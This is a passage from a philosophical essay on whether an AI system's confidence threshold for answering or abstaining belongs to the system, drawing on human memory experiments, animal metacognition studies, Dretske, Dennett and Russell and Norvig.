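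Human thresholds seem to depend on more than payoffs and ability at the task. In *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait*, Kantner and Lindsay (2012) found large differences between people even when there were no payoffs. Their participants studied a list of words and then judged whether each word in a longer list was old or new. The threshold in this task is the strength of memory a person requires before calling a word old. One of the most liberal participants called 92% of the old words old, but also 73% of the new ones. One of the most cautious called only 44% of the old words old, and 2% of the new ones.

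These differences lasted. The correlation between people's thresholds on two tests 10 minutes apart was 0.67, after allowing for how well they could tell old words from new. In another group, tested a week apart, the correlation was 0.73. Thresholds for words also predicted thresholds for paintings, though less closely.

A stable threshold in one task does not imply a general level of caution. Kantner and Lindsay also gave participants a quiz of 50 questions, each with two possible answers. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and participants could pass. They had no financial reason to pass, since even a blind guess would break even on average and nobody could end the quiz owing money. Participants still passed on a quarter of the questions on average, with individual totals from 0 to 31. Those who passed often in one half of the quiz tended to do so in the other half,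 but how often participants passed was unrelated to how cautious they were in the memory test.

In those experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith gave each person only one set of payoffs. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, changed the payoffs for the same people. Thirty-nine students took memory tests for faces in ten sessions over six weeks. They earned 5 cents for each right answer. In one condition they lost 10 cents for calling a new face old, and in another they lost 10 cents for calling an old face new. To earn the most, a student should call a face old in the first condition only if it is at least 75% likely to be old, and in the second if it is at least 25% likely.

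On average, the students moved their thresholds in the right direction, but some moved a long way every time and others hardly moved at all. The median correlation between how far they moved in one session and the next was 0.75. In a second experiment, where the researchers changed the proportion of old faces instead of the payoffs, it was 0.83. How far people moved was unrelated to the threshold they used when neither error carried a penalty.

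Failing to shift their threshold could cost participants money. In a later experiment with the same payoffs, one participant who did not shift at all on average earned a bonus of $9.75, while another who shifted a long way earned $24.25, despite being slightly worse at the underlying tasks. Layher and colleagues found no link between shifting and risk aversion, working memory or self-reported motivation to do well.

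They conclude that people who barely shift their thresholds could shift them further but are unwilling to. Their evidence is that nearly everyone used much more extreme thresholds when deciding which judgements to rate as highly confident. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because in one of their experiments the thresholds people used for high confidence did not predict how far they shifted. Rating confidence and shifting a threshold may therefore draw on different abilities.

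Unwillingness fits an earlier experiment they describe, in which researchers told participants that the study phase had malfunctioned and that they had seen no faces. Since participants had nothing to remember, their best strategy was to give the safer answer every time. Some still tried to recognise faces, using features such as skin tone that the researchers had told them were irrelevant. These participants seem to have cared more about trying to be right on each face than about the overall result.

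### Thresholds learned from feedback

The students in these experiments knew the payoffs, but people can also acquire a threshold without being told about it. Layher and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the feedback so that only one of the two types of error received positive feedback. Participants gradually shifted towards the rewarded error without realising it. But when people are told that a shift would help them, those who shift do so at once.

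Ido Erev's cutoff-learning model, published in 1998, describes how the gradual kind of shift could happen. In the model, a person has a range of possible cutoffs and picks among them partly by chance. When a cutoff leads to a good payoff, the person becomes more likely to pick that cutoff and its neighbours. The person does not need to know the payoff schedule.

Learning of this kind tends to be slow because most trials do not help a person choose between nearby thresholds. For example, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 does not change the person's decision about an answer held with 0.95 or 0.40 confidence. Only answers with confidence between the two thresholds can show which is better, and a single payoff may mislead because an answer that is probably right will sometimes be wrong.

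When people learn from feedback and one kind of outcome pays more than another, they most often settle on a threshold between the one that maximizes earnings and the one that minimizes errors. One explanation is that they value being right as well as being paid, and that typical feedback encourages this by showing them after every trial whether they were right. If so, the value they place on being right affects their threshold along with the experimenter's payoffs.

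### Children and insight

Children can often judge how well they remember something before they can use that judgement. Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti write in *Developmental Differences in Subjective Recollection and Its Role in Decision Making* that children can monitor their memory by around preschool age, but that control tends to develop later. In one study they review, third-graders were as good as fifth-graders at judging which items they would remember, but only the fifth-graders used these judgements to study effectively.

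Selmeczy and colleagues tested 6- to 10-year-olds and adults on pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, participants chose the one they had seen before. They put their answer in a treasure box if they wanted it to count towards a reward, or in a trash can if they did not. The researchers designed some pairs to produce a strong feeling of remembering but more mistakes. Participants of all ages put more of these answers in the treasure box, so they followed the feeling rather than their accuracy, as the students did with deceptive questions.

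When the researchers limited the number of answers that could go in the box, this pattern disappeared in the 6- and 7-year-olds. It returned in another experiment, where participants had to count the answers they selected. Young children can therefore base a decision on a feeling of remembering, but whether they do depends on how complicated the decision is. Some language models had similar difficulty combining steps they could carry out separately.

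Adults may also have some insight into how cautious they are being. In *Metacognitive insight into decision caution*, Visser, Daenen and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and instructed them to be cautious in one condition and impulsive in the other. After each decision, participants rated their own caution from 0 to 100.

Participants could have produced sensible ratings just by noticing how long they took to decide. In simulations by Visser and colleagues, ratings based on the threshold depended on whether the decision was right, because a low threshold leads to more errors, but ratings based only on time did not. Participants' ratings depended on both time and correctness, so the researchers concluded that people have insight into their thresholds.

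Another explanation is that participants sometimes sensed they had made a mistake and so rated themselves as less cautious. The threshold in this task is also the amount of evidence a person gathers before deciding, not the confidence they need to give an answer rather than withhold it. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that students who leave an exam question blank know how strict a standard they are using.

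### The argument from outside influence

Koriat and Goldsmith set the payoffs, and their students turned them into thresholds within minutes. A program with a threshold of 0.8 in its code never does this, so it cannot become more cautious on the next question when the penalty rises, as a student can. Personal habits also affect students' thresholds, so two students with the same payoffs and similar memories may withhold very different numbers of answers, whereas two copies of the program will apply 0.8 identically.

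A trained model has more in common with the students, since training also turns payoffs into a threshold that may be far from the ideal. Kumaran and colleagues found that models, too, differ from one another under the same instructions. But once training ends, a model may not respond to new payoffs. The frontier models that barely reacted to higher penalties resemble the people in Layher and colleagues' experiments who hardly shifted their thresholds, although for those people, at least, there is some evidence that they could have.

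The experimenters raised the students' average threshold by 0.23 when they increased a penalty from 1 shekel to 10. Psychologists do not usually take this to mean that the students had lost control. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, call the decision to give or withhold an answer "personal control", and they study it by setting payoffs. If the constant and the trained threshold could not be the system's own because people outside the system set them, the students' thresholds would not be their own either.

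People do not choose most of what makes them cautious. Upbringing, schooling and earlier rewards are outside influences too, so appealing to the students' own habits of caution does not defend the principle. Those influences came long before the experiment, but a language model's training also happened before anyone typed a prompt.

A more careful objection is that the experimenters only influenced the students' thresholds, while the engineer completely determined the program's. That difference is real, but the objection replaces the original principle with one about how much the system contributes to its threshold. Under the new principle, designers' choice of rewards is not enough to show that a trained threshold isn't the system's own. The new principle also has to specify what counts as a contribution. Missing the ideal threshold is not enough, since a faulty thermostat also misses its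 setting.

The engineer's involvement is therefore not a sufficient reason to deny that the constant is the program's own, though none of this shows that it is.

How an influence works may matter more than its source. Suppose experimenters could use an electrode to set a student's threshold at 0.84 without the student knowing. Many people would deny that the resulting caution was the student's own, even though 0.84 was also the average among students who had heard about the larger penalty. Both influences come from outside, but only the students who heard about the penalty could take it into account.

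It is less clear whether participants who received secretly altered feedback had a threshold of their own. They made every decision themselves but did not know that the feedback was changing their threshold. If this means the threshold was not their own, then much ordinary caution is not people's own either, because people learn much of it from rewards and punishments without noticing. If the threshold was still their own, then a trained model's threshold cannot be disqualified just because the model had no information about the rewards that shaped it.

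## Animals trained to decline a test

Researchers can't explain a payoff schedule to a monkey or a dolphin, so they use food and delays to teach it to decline difficult questions. Any threshold the animal ends up with therefore comes from learning under reward, as a trained model's does. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have been suspicious of these thresholds, mainly because they question whether the animal has a confidence threshold at all.

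### Tones and dots

In an early experiment, published in 1995, a dolphin had to press one paddle if a tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin decline the trial. It declined most often when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 hertz, where the correct answer was hardest to judge. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004) describe the experiment in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*.

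The dolphin also slowed down and wavered. In *Dolphins on the witness stand*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) suggested developing such hesitation into a separate measure of an animal's confidence. They pointed out that without one, these experiments show monitoring only through the decision to decline, so an animal that monitors well but ignores the result looks the same as one that cannot monitor.

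*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a similar task for monkeys. A rhesus macaque called Murph saw a box containing white dots at one of 60 density levels. The correct response was "sparse" for levels 1 to 30 and "dense" for levels 31 to 60. A right answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a timeout in which Murph could earn nothing. He could also decline a trial, which brought up the next one with no food or timeout. Over about 3,000 trials, Murph declined mainly near the boundary between levels 30 and 31, where he made the most errors. People often show the same pattern and say they declined because they felt unsure.

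### What the rewards could have taught

A monkey could behave like Murph without estimating its own chance of being right. Answering displays of medium density often led to timeouts, so the monkey may have learned to decline them, which was the only other response available. In effect, it would have learned to sort displays into sparse, medium and dense. The same doubt applies to the program that learns from a question's wording to skip treaty dates.

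In many experiments, declining also earned some food, which gave the animal a further reason to decline. In one experiment, orangutans could choose between two blue cups, one of which hid two grapes, or take a yellow cup that always hid one grape. They took the yellow cup more often when they had not seen where the two grapes went. They may have known that they did not know where the grapes were, or learned to take the sure grape whenever something blocked their view.

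Psychologists take such explanations seriously partly because of Morgan's canon, a traditional rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, write that associative explanations long dominated the field.

One experiment tested whether declining is just a third response to a class of displays. Six capuchin monkeys did two versions of the dot task. In one they could decline the middling displays, and in the other they earned food for a "middle" response to the same displays. They used the "middle" response but hardly ever declined. Five of the six did the same when the researchers matched the pace and rewards. Capuchins can learn to pick out middling displays, but this was not enough to make most of them decline. This suggests that the macaques that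 do decline may have learned something more.

### Choosing before the test appears

*Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012) describes Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared. After a delay, on two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose between two symbols, one for taking a memory test and one for declining it. On the remaining third, it had to take the test. A monkey that took the test had to pick out the original picture, and got a peanut if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. A monkey that declined got an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut.

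Given these payoffs, a monkey that values a peanut at v pellets should take the test when its chance of being right exceeds 1/v. This ideal threshold is 0.5 if a peanut is worth two pellets and 0.25 if it is worth four. Hampton chose the foods, but the best threshold for each monkey also depended on how much it liked peanuts relative to pellets.

The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. As the delay increased from 12.5 to 200 seconds, they remembered less and declined more, and the gap in accuracy between chosen and compulsory tests grew.

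Suppose a monkey gets every remembered picture right and guesses correctly on half of those it has forgotten. If it remembers 60 pictures out of 100 after a short delay, it will score 80% on compulsory tests. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will score 100% on the tests it chooses. After a long delay, when it remembers only 20, the scores will be 60% and 100%, so the gap doubles from 20 points to 40. A monkey that had merely learned to decline after long delays would show no gap between chosen and compulsory tests with the same delay, because it could not tell which pictures it remembered.

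Choosing first also addresses an explanation known as response competition. An animal that sees the test pictures and the option to decline together may decline just because none of the pictures attracts it. Hampton's monkeys chose before the test pictures appeared.

It can matter whether pigeons see a test before they decide to take it. In an experiment by Inman and Shettleworth, pigeons earned six pellets for a right answer and three for declining, so the ideal threshold was 0.5. Some pigeons were more accurate on chosen tests when the pictures and the option to decline appeared together. When they had to choose before seeing the pictures, none clearly did better on chosen tests. Later results with birds are more mixed. In another study that Roberts and colleagues review, six pigeons and three bantams could bet on an answer after giving it, and eight of the nine made the safe bet more often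 when they had been wrong.

Crystal (2019) calls the gap in accuracy between chosen and compulsory tests "accuracy divergence" and discusses models that account for such data without metacognition. In such a model, the strength of a memory could compete with a fixed attraction to declining. But the monkey would then be responding to more than what it could see, because the strength of its memory is an internal signal that helps predict whether it will be right. The remaining disagreement would be about how sophisticated such a signal has to be to count as an estimate. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive", and that some of their metacognition appears to rely on introspecting private mental states.

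### Delayed and reordered feedback

Hampton's monkeys still found out the result of each test immediately. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues tried to stop animals from linking particular displays to their consequences. Humans and monkeys completed a block of trials before receiving any feedback, and the feedback did not follow the order of their answers. After three right answers and one wrong one, for example, a monkey would receive all its rewards and then a timeout, so it could not tell which display had caused the timeout. The humans and one of the two monkeys still declined adaptively.

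Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined this kind of feedback with a series of different tasks, so that what the animals learned about one set of displays would help little with the next. Humans and monkeys again declined the hardest trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys might be monitoring their own decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

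Delayed feedback makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn which displays lead to timeouts. Suppose a monkey gets half of the hard displays right and all of the easy ones, and averages 80% on the other three trials in a block of four. It then averages 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 right answers per block if the remaining display is hard and 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 if it is easy. A learner that shared the credit equally among all four answers would give the hard display an average of 0.725 and the easy one 0.85. With immediate feedback, the values would be 0.5 and 1. The difference with delayed feedback is a quarter as large, but a simple learner could still detect it over thousands of trials.

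Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain the results of Couchman and colleagues. In his model, each combination of a display and a response has a strength that depends on its history of reward. Models of this kind also assume that perception is imprecise, so a level 10 display might look like a level 8 or a level 12. What the animal learns about one density therefore affects its response to similar ones, and it could be reluctant to answer a difficult display even if it had never received immediate feedback on that exact display.

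### Two models that fit equally well

In their 2015 paper, Smith and colleagues asked what such a model's success proves. They fitted an associative model to Murph's results, a set of 180 proportions, one for each of the three responses at each of the 60 densities. In the model, the "sparse" and "dense" responses are each strongest at their own end of the scale and weaken towards the middle, where errors are common. Declining always has the same consequence, so its strength is constant, and the model predicts it wherever both other responses are weaker. The model's predictions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

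They then fitted a "metacognitive" model, in which Murph declined whenever a display's density seemed to be between 27.1 and 34.2. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.4 points. Both models had two adjustable numbers. When Smith and colleagues used the metacognitive model to reproduce the associative model's predictions, the two sets of predictions differed by an average of about 0.1 points. The models were effectively the same mathematically, so fitting either one to an animal's behaviour could not show how the animal produced it.

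Smith and colleagues consider a general capacity to monitor uncertainty at least as simple an explanation as associative learning, because it would cover many tasks that otherwise need separate associative explanations. But their "metacognitive" model doesn't require such a capacity. The figures 27.1 and 34.2 are densities, not levels of confidence, so a monkey could apply both by judging how crowded the display looked. Researchers have to change the task to find out whether the monkey also judges its own chance of being right.

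Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. They consider the evidence on capuchins unclear, and they think no experimental design completely rules out other explanations. For example, an animal might decline a test because it feels anxious, without being aware that it is uncertain. This difference matters for consciousness, but anxiety that reliably rose with the chance of error could still serve as an internal estimate of that chance. They also describe studies in which monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex behaved as if they did not know things they did know. This is evidence that the monkeys' judgements about their knowledge were partly separate from the knowledge itself.

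Researchers are still comparing judgements made before a test with those made during it. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) adjusted the delay for each monkey until it got between 45% and 70% of its answers right, adding 4 seconds after sessions above that range and removing 2 seconds after sessions below it. Each monkey therefore had some memories good enough for a test and others weak enough to give it a reason to decline.

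### Having an estimate and owning its use

Learning by reward counts against the animal in this debate, but it often counts in the system's favour in debates about machines, because a threshold learned from successes and failures seems more the system's own than a constant an engineer typed. The two debates are about different questions, though. Comparative psychologists mainly ask whether the response depends on an internal estimate at all. Anyone can see from the code that the program with 0.8 in it has an estimate and uses it, so the dispute there is about whether the way it uses the estimate belongs to the program.

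Training raises doubt about whether a monkey estimates its own performance only because reward could have produced the same behaviour without an estimate. A trained monkey may still make one. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, distinguishes between feedback from the environment and feedback from the mental activity itself, such as how quickly it proceeds. An animal can learn which of these internal signals have accompanied success and use them to decide what to do. Its threshold would then come from reinforcement but still apply to an estimate of its own performance.

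Testing animals on new tasks can help show whether they decline based on an estimate of how sure they are. Suppose one monkey declines dot displays between levels 27 and 34, and another declines whenever it is less than 80% sure. They might behave identically with dots. If both then had to compare tones, the first monkey's rule would no longer apply, while the second could decline the difficult tones immediately. The transfer has to happen before rewards in the new task can teach the animal which tones to avoid. Even then, the animal might be responding to its own hesitation, a cue that occurs in many tasks. A failure to generalise is also hard to interpret because, as Goldsmith and Koriat point out, an animal may monitor its memory without using the result to control its response.

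Generalisation cannot show whether an animal's use of its confidence estimate is its own. The program with a typed threshold generalises perfectly in this sense, because it applies 0.8 to its confidence in any answer, but an engineer chose that number. A monkey that had only learned to avoid middling displays would fail the test with tones, but its habit of avoiding those displays might still be its own.

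Goldsmith and Koriat propose a different experiment, in which researchers change the reward for accuracy and check whether the animal's threshold moves while its confidence stays the same. This comes closer to testing whether the threshold is the animal's own, because it examines how the animal uses its confidence. But a program that stored the penalty for errors and used it to recalculate its threshold would pass, even though its designers had written the formula.

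## Whether learning makes a threshold the system's own

A monkey that adjusted its threshold to new rewards and a program that recalculated its threshold from a stored penalty could behave in the same way. Anyone who credits the adjustment to the monkey but not to the program must appeal to something besides behaviour. One possible difference is the threshold's origin, since the monkey's came from its own successes and failures, while the program's came from an engineer who already knew what thresholds are for.

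*Explaining Behavior* (1988), by the philosopher Fred Dretske, suggests a strong version of this view. Dretske wanted to show how beliefs can explain what people do even though nerve impulses already explain how their bodies move. He was not writing about thresholds or ownership, but his answer gives a fairly precise sense in which learning could make control the learner's own.

### What wired the thermostat

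Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates Dretske's main distinction with a household thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets the process going. The structuring cause is whatever arranged the system so that a fall in temperature turns on the heater and not the washing machine, which in this case was somebody connecting the wires earlier.

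Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days. The bending of a metal strip explains why the door opens now, but not why someone connected the thermostat to the door. They might have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. Dretske applies the same distinction to computers in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

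Dretske's account of meaning starts from indication, a reliable correlation between one state of affairs and another. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. Indication involves no purpose. For Dretske, an internal state represents something only when it has the function of indicating that thing. The state gets this function when something puts it in control of behaviour *because* of what it indicates.

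In a thermostat, an engineer connects the metal strip to the heater because they know that the strip's curve indicates the temperature. The strip's correlation with temperature helps explain the wiring, but only because the engineer knows about it.

Learning can give an internal state control over a rat's behavior without an engineer. Suppose that pressing a lever earns food only when a light is on. A state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on the rat's paw. The rat presses the lever by chance while the light is on, gets food, and after enough repetitions the brain state comes to cause pressing. If food had not depended on the light, the state would not have gained this control. The state therefore controls the paw because of what it indicated, and nobody had to know that the state existed. Dretske describes beliefs as "those internal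 structures that have acquired control over output" in this way.

### The typed 0.8 and the trained 0.8

Suppose the program with 0.8 in its code abstains on a tax question because its confidence is 0.6. The question and the score are the triggering causes. The structuring cause is an engineer who knew that low scores tend to go with wrong answers, decided that an error was four times as bad as a correct answer was good, and wrote the comparison accordingly. Nothing that had happened to the program made its low scores lead to abstention, so it would have abstained even if this had been the first question it received.

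In the program that learned to abstain under a payoff of −4 for each wrong answer, some internal state varies early in training with the chance that the answer is right, but does not yet affect whether the program abstains. Answering earns more than abstaining when that chance is above 0.8 and less when it is below. Training therefore links the state to abstention because the state varied with correctness. This can happen without any engineer finding the state or knowing it exists.

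If the score were worthless, an engineer who wrongly believed that it tracked correctness would still install a threshold. But training would not reinforce abstaining at low scores, because doing so would bring no advantage. The trained threshold therefore depends on how the score was actually related to errors, not just on what somebody believed about it. This is probably the best reason to think that the trained program has a better claim to its threshold.

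However, the argument is a better explanation of why confidence controls abstention than of why the threshold is 0.8. If the penalty for an error had been 1 instead of 4, the threshold would have been near 0.5, even though the internal state would have had the same relation to correctness.

Dretske's own account of the thermostat allows for this difference. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that the strip registering the temperature corresponds to a belief, and the temperature the householder wants corresponds to a desire. The furnace comes on only when the registered temperature falls below the desired one. In the question-answering program, confidence corresponds to the belief and the threshold to the desire, since the threshold reflects how much an error matters. An engineer chose the −4, even though learning may give the program's confidence its role.

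The ideal threshold for each of Hampton's monkeys depended partly on its taste for peanuts, which Hampton did not decide. Ludwig explains that Dretske identifies a basic desire for a reward with a tendency to form links between internal states and the movements that bring the reward. A rat has this tendency whether or not anyone is training it, but a language model has it only while engineers run a training procedure that changes its parameters in response to reward.

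The philosopher Alva Noë argues in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* that even the most primitive organism at least seems to have interests of its own, such as food and survival, while a self-driving car's "intention" to avoid an obstacle comes from its designers. If a system must have such interests for a threshold to be its own, learning from rewards will not supply them, so a learned threshold is no more the system's own than one a designer typed in.

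### Whether meaning does any of the work

Several critics argue that Dretske's account does not establish what he intended. Ludwig's main objection concerns timing. For Dretske, an internal state represents something only after it has acquired the function of indicating it, which it does by gaining control over behaviour. By then the control already exists, so only the earlier correlation, and not the state's meaning, can explain how it arose. In the trained program, low confidence came to cause abstention because it had been correlated with wrong answers. Its function of signalling doubt is a result of the same process.

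Ludwig reports Dretske's reply that meaning still helps to explain behaviour by pointing to the facts that did the causing. Ludwig answers that we could then cite those facts and leave meaning out.

A reliable correlation between the score and correctness may not even be necessary. Suppose that a score has no lasting connection with correctness but happens to be low on most of the wrong answers in a small training set. Training will still link low scores to abstention, because low scores and errors occurred together in that set.

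A defender of learned ownership can give up Dretske's claim about meaning and still argue that the program's own errors shaped it during training. But this weakens the argument, because part of its appeal was that the internal state came to mean something to the system itself. Without that, the trained and typed thresholds differ in their causal histories, and the typed threshold's history includes an engineer's decision. The defender has to explain why only the trained threshold's history makes the control the system's own.

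Another criticism of Dretske, which *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes as widespread, is that he explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when his critics wanted to know what the state contributes on each occasion. The paper argues that his approach can be extended to single occasions. The criticism matters for thresholds because a program whose threshold was typed in and one whose threshold was learned may go through the same steps on any one question, such as producing a score of 0.6 and abstaining. Someone who asks whether the program controlled itself on that occasion could reasonably object to an answer about what happened months earlier.

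Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may reply in kind, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. A learning history that connects a state to one movement does not explain the other things the state might lead to. If users gave the trained program a new option to ask for help, and it did so when its confidence was low, the history that linked low confidence to "I don't know" would not by itself explain the request.

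Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's account fits what biologists know about conditioning quite well, although it is a poor model of human thought. A program that only answers or abstains, and that learned to do so from rewards, is much closer to the rat than to the person deciding how to respond to an insult. Ludwig's point about flexible behaviour is therefore a weaker objection here than it is to Dretske's theory of belief, but his point about timing applies just as much.

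### Natural selection as the engineer

If a threshold is second-rate because a designer put it there, the same might be true of much that evolution put into people and animals. Dennett (1988) uses this kind of argument in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* to attack the idea that minds have a kind of meaning no artifact could have. Philosophers call that meaning original or underived, to distinguish it from meaning that depends on how people use something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, "%" means percent because of a collective arrangement, while thoughts seem to have their contents without one.

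Dennett begins with a vending machine whose coin detector accepts American quarters and some Panamanian coins of the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting one of the Panamanian coins is an error. If a soft-drink company in Panama selects the detector to recognise the local coins, accepting an American quarter becomes the error instead. The detector is the same inside in both cases, but its job depends on what somebody selected it to do.

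He then imagines a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The sleeper cannot give it instructions, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which might work against the sleeper. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are still only borrowed from its builder, then ours are borrowed too, since natural selection built our ancestors as machines for preserving genes. The robot might ignore the purpose it was built for, just as we may ignore the purpose of preserving our genes.

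In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske wrote that people could create an artifact that acquired original meaning, but "not one that (at the moment of creation, as it were) had it". A robot's first days or years of learning could give some of its internal states functions that its engineers had not assigned. A trained threshold could therefore count as the system's own, even though the system is a machine.

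Requiring learning excludes anything inborn, such as a newly hatched cuckoo's behavior of rolling the other eggs out of the nest. Dretske accepted this and told Dennett that he did not think there were any innate concepts or beliefs. Dennett replies that learning and natural selection are both processes of trial and error. If a rat's successes can give a brain state a function within the rat's lifetime, a species' successes should be able to do the same over many generations. An animal's threshold would then be as much its own if it was born cautious as if it had learned caution.

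The origin theorist could still try to separate evolution from engineering. Natural selection has no foresight and does not represent its reasons, as Dennett stresses, while an engineer who types 0.8 knows why. On this view, the threshold is not the program's own because a designer had its purpose in mind. But suppose an engineer generates 1,000 copies of the program with random constants, tests them all with an error penalty of 4 and keeps the best, which contains 0.8. Since nobody chose that number, the surviving program would own its threshold, even though its code would be identical to that of a program whose engineer had typed 0.8 on purpose. The origin theorist could reply that the engineer chose the penalty and ran the test, but engineers also choose the penalty and run the training for the learned threshold, so the same reply would count against the system's owning that one.

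Dennett's argument removes a reason for ranking designed control below evolved control, but he does not conclude that the program owns its threshold. He thinks that when two interpretations of what something is for are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right. His argument might therefore leave the question of whose control it is without a single answer.

He also endorses an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dretske needs a point at which learning ends and the state's function becomes fixed, since otherwise any mistake could count as more learning. Fodor questions whether anything marks that point. For animals, any such point looks arbitrary. Many language models do have one, because developers stop training and release a file of fixed parameters. But the objection applies to the self-revising program, because it keeps learning from every answer it gives.

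### Design by a slower route

An engineer who wants a threshold of 0.8 can either type it in or set the error penalty to 4 and train the program. If the trained threshold turns out to be 0.7, the engineer can raise the penalty and retrain until the measured threshold is 0.8. This extra effort does not seem to transfer ownership to the program, because the engineer had the number in mind throughout and used training to install it.

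The same could be true of a rat. In Lockery and Stich's account, the experimenter introduces the connection between the light, the lever and the food. An experimenter who wants the rat to press only when the light is on can arrange the rewards to produce that behavior. The experimenter's plan and the rat's experience are then both structuring causes of the pressing, so a plan behind the training does not show that the learning played no causal role.

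Training and the engineer's choice of penalty explain different things. Low confidence leads the trained program to abstain, when some other internal state might have done so, because low confidence went with errors in training. The program abstains at 0.7 but not at 0.85 because the engineer chose a penalty of 4, or adjusted the penalty until that happened. An origin view that separates these explanations can credit the program with the link between low confidence and abstaining, and the engineer with the level of confidence below which it abstains.

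Most training is less deliberate than this. He and colleagues found that a technical step in a common training method can cancel most of the penalty's effect, so the threshold may reflect neither what the designers wanted nor anything the program needs. The fact that designers did not intend a threshold is not enough to make it the program's own.

### Own errors and supplied labels

Dretske's account may not distinguish learning from the consequences of one's own mistakes from copying answers that somebody else has marked, though people often feel that the two are different. Lockery and Stich compare operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on something the animal does, such as pressing a lever, with classical conditioning, in which it depends only on events around the animal. Pavlov's dogs, for example, received meat powder after a bell whatever they did. Lockery and Stich argue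 that Dretske's analysis extends to both, since in both an internal state can gain control over movement because of what it indicates.

Training on labels has a similar structure. In Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, the model learned to imitate "I don't know" labels on questions it had always answered incorrectly. The model was not penalized for guessing, but an internal state that correlated with failure would also have correlated with the label, and training could link that state to abstention for that reason. On Dretske's account, this counts as much as learning from reward.

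The case is different if the labels come from another model's failures. Suppose researchers train a strong model to say "I don't know" wherever a weak one fails. The states that gain control are those that indicate which questions are hard for the weak model. The strong model will decline questions it could have answered, and its abstentions will not depend on its own chance of being right. Dretske's account does distinguish this case, because it depends on what a state indicated during training. The dividing line is whether training depends on the system's own performance, and training with rewards or labels can fall on either side.

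Someone who thinks that control becomes a system's own only through the consequences of action would have to add that as a separate requirement. That requirement would exclude students who leave treaty dates blank because a teacher who had marked their tests advised them to, though most people would probably still say those students decide for themselves.

Thresholds that engineers fit to test data are also an awkward case. In Dong and Shinnou's method, the model's errors on calibration questions help determine the threshold, but engineers decided in advance that the uncertainty score would control the gate. This is nearly the reverse of the trained program, where experience created the link and the designers' payoffs determined the threshold.

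### Autonomy as reliance on experience

Artificial intelligence has its own standard of autonomy based on origin. In their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. On this view, autonomy is a matter of degree, and one part of a system can have more of it than another. For example, a language model may have learned nearly all its facts from data but still use a confidence threshold that a person set by hand.

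| Version | What people supplied | What experience supplied | Autonomy of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed constant | The number and the comparison | Nothing | None |
| Instruction | The number, in the prompt | The ability to follow instructions | Little |
| Trained | The payoffs and the training questions | The link to confidence, and its level under those payoffs | Some, but fixed after training |
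| Self-revising | The starting value, target error rate and step size | Every later change | Most |

For the instructed version, the table lists the number as the designers' knowledge, even though the model receives it while running. This is debatable, because a prompt is input, so the model in one sense perceives the "0.8" it reads there. But if perceiving its orders made an agent autonomous, designers could make any program autonomous by sending it the constant in a message.

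Whether the trained version's threshold counts as its own depends on when the agent begins to exist. If training is part of the agent's life, the threshold came from its experience. If training is part of its manufacture, the agent starts work with a threshold it can't revise, which makes it nearly as dependent on its designers as the program with the constant. If a change in the tax law made their answers less reliable, both would keep their old thresholds, while the self-revising program would raise its own, as long as it received information about its errors.

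Russell and Norvig's definition captures that difference well. They want autonomous agents for the practical reason that an agent that learns can make up for what its designer got wrong. But their definition measures where information came from, and it gives some strange results as a measure of ownership. If the designers of the self-revising program had happened to start it at the ideal threshold, it would have had less to learn and more of its good performance would have depended on their knowledge, even though its ability to adjust itself would have been the same.

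### The trained program and its copy

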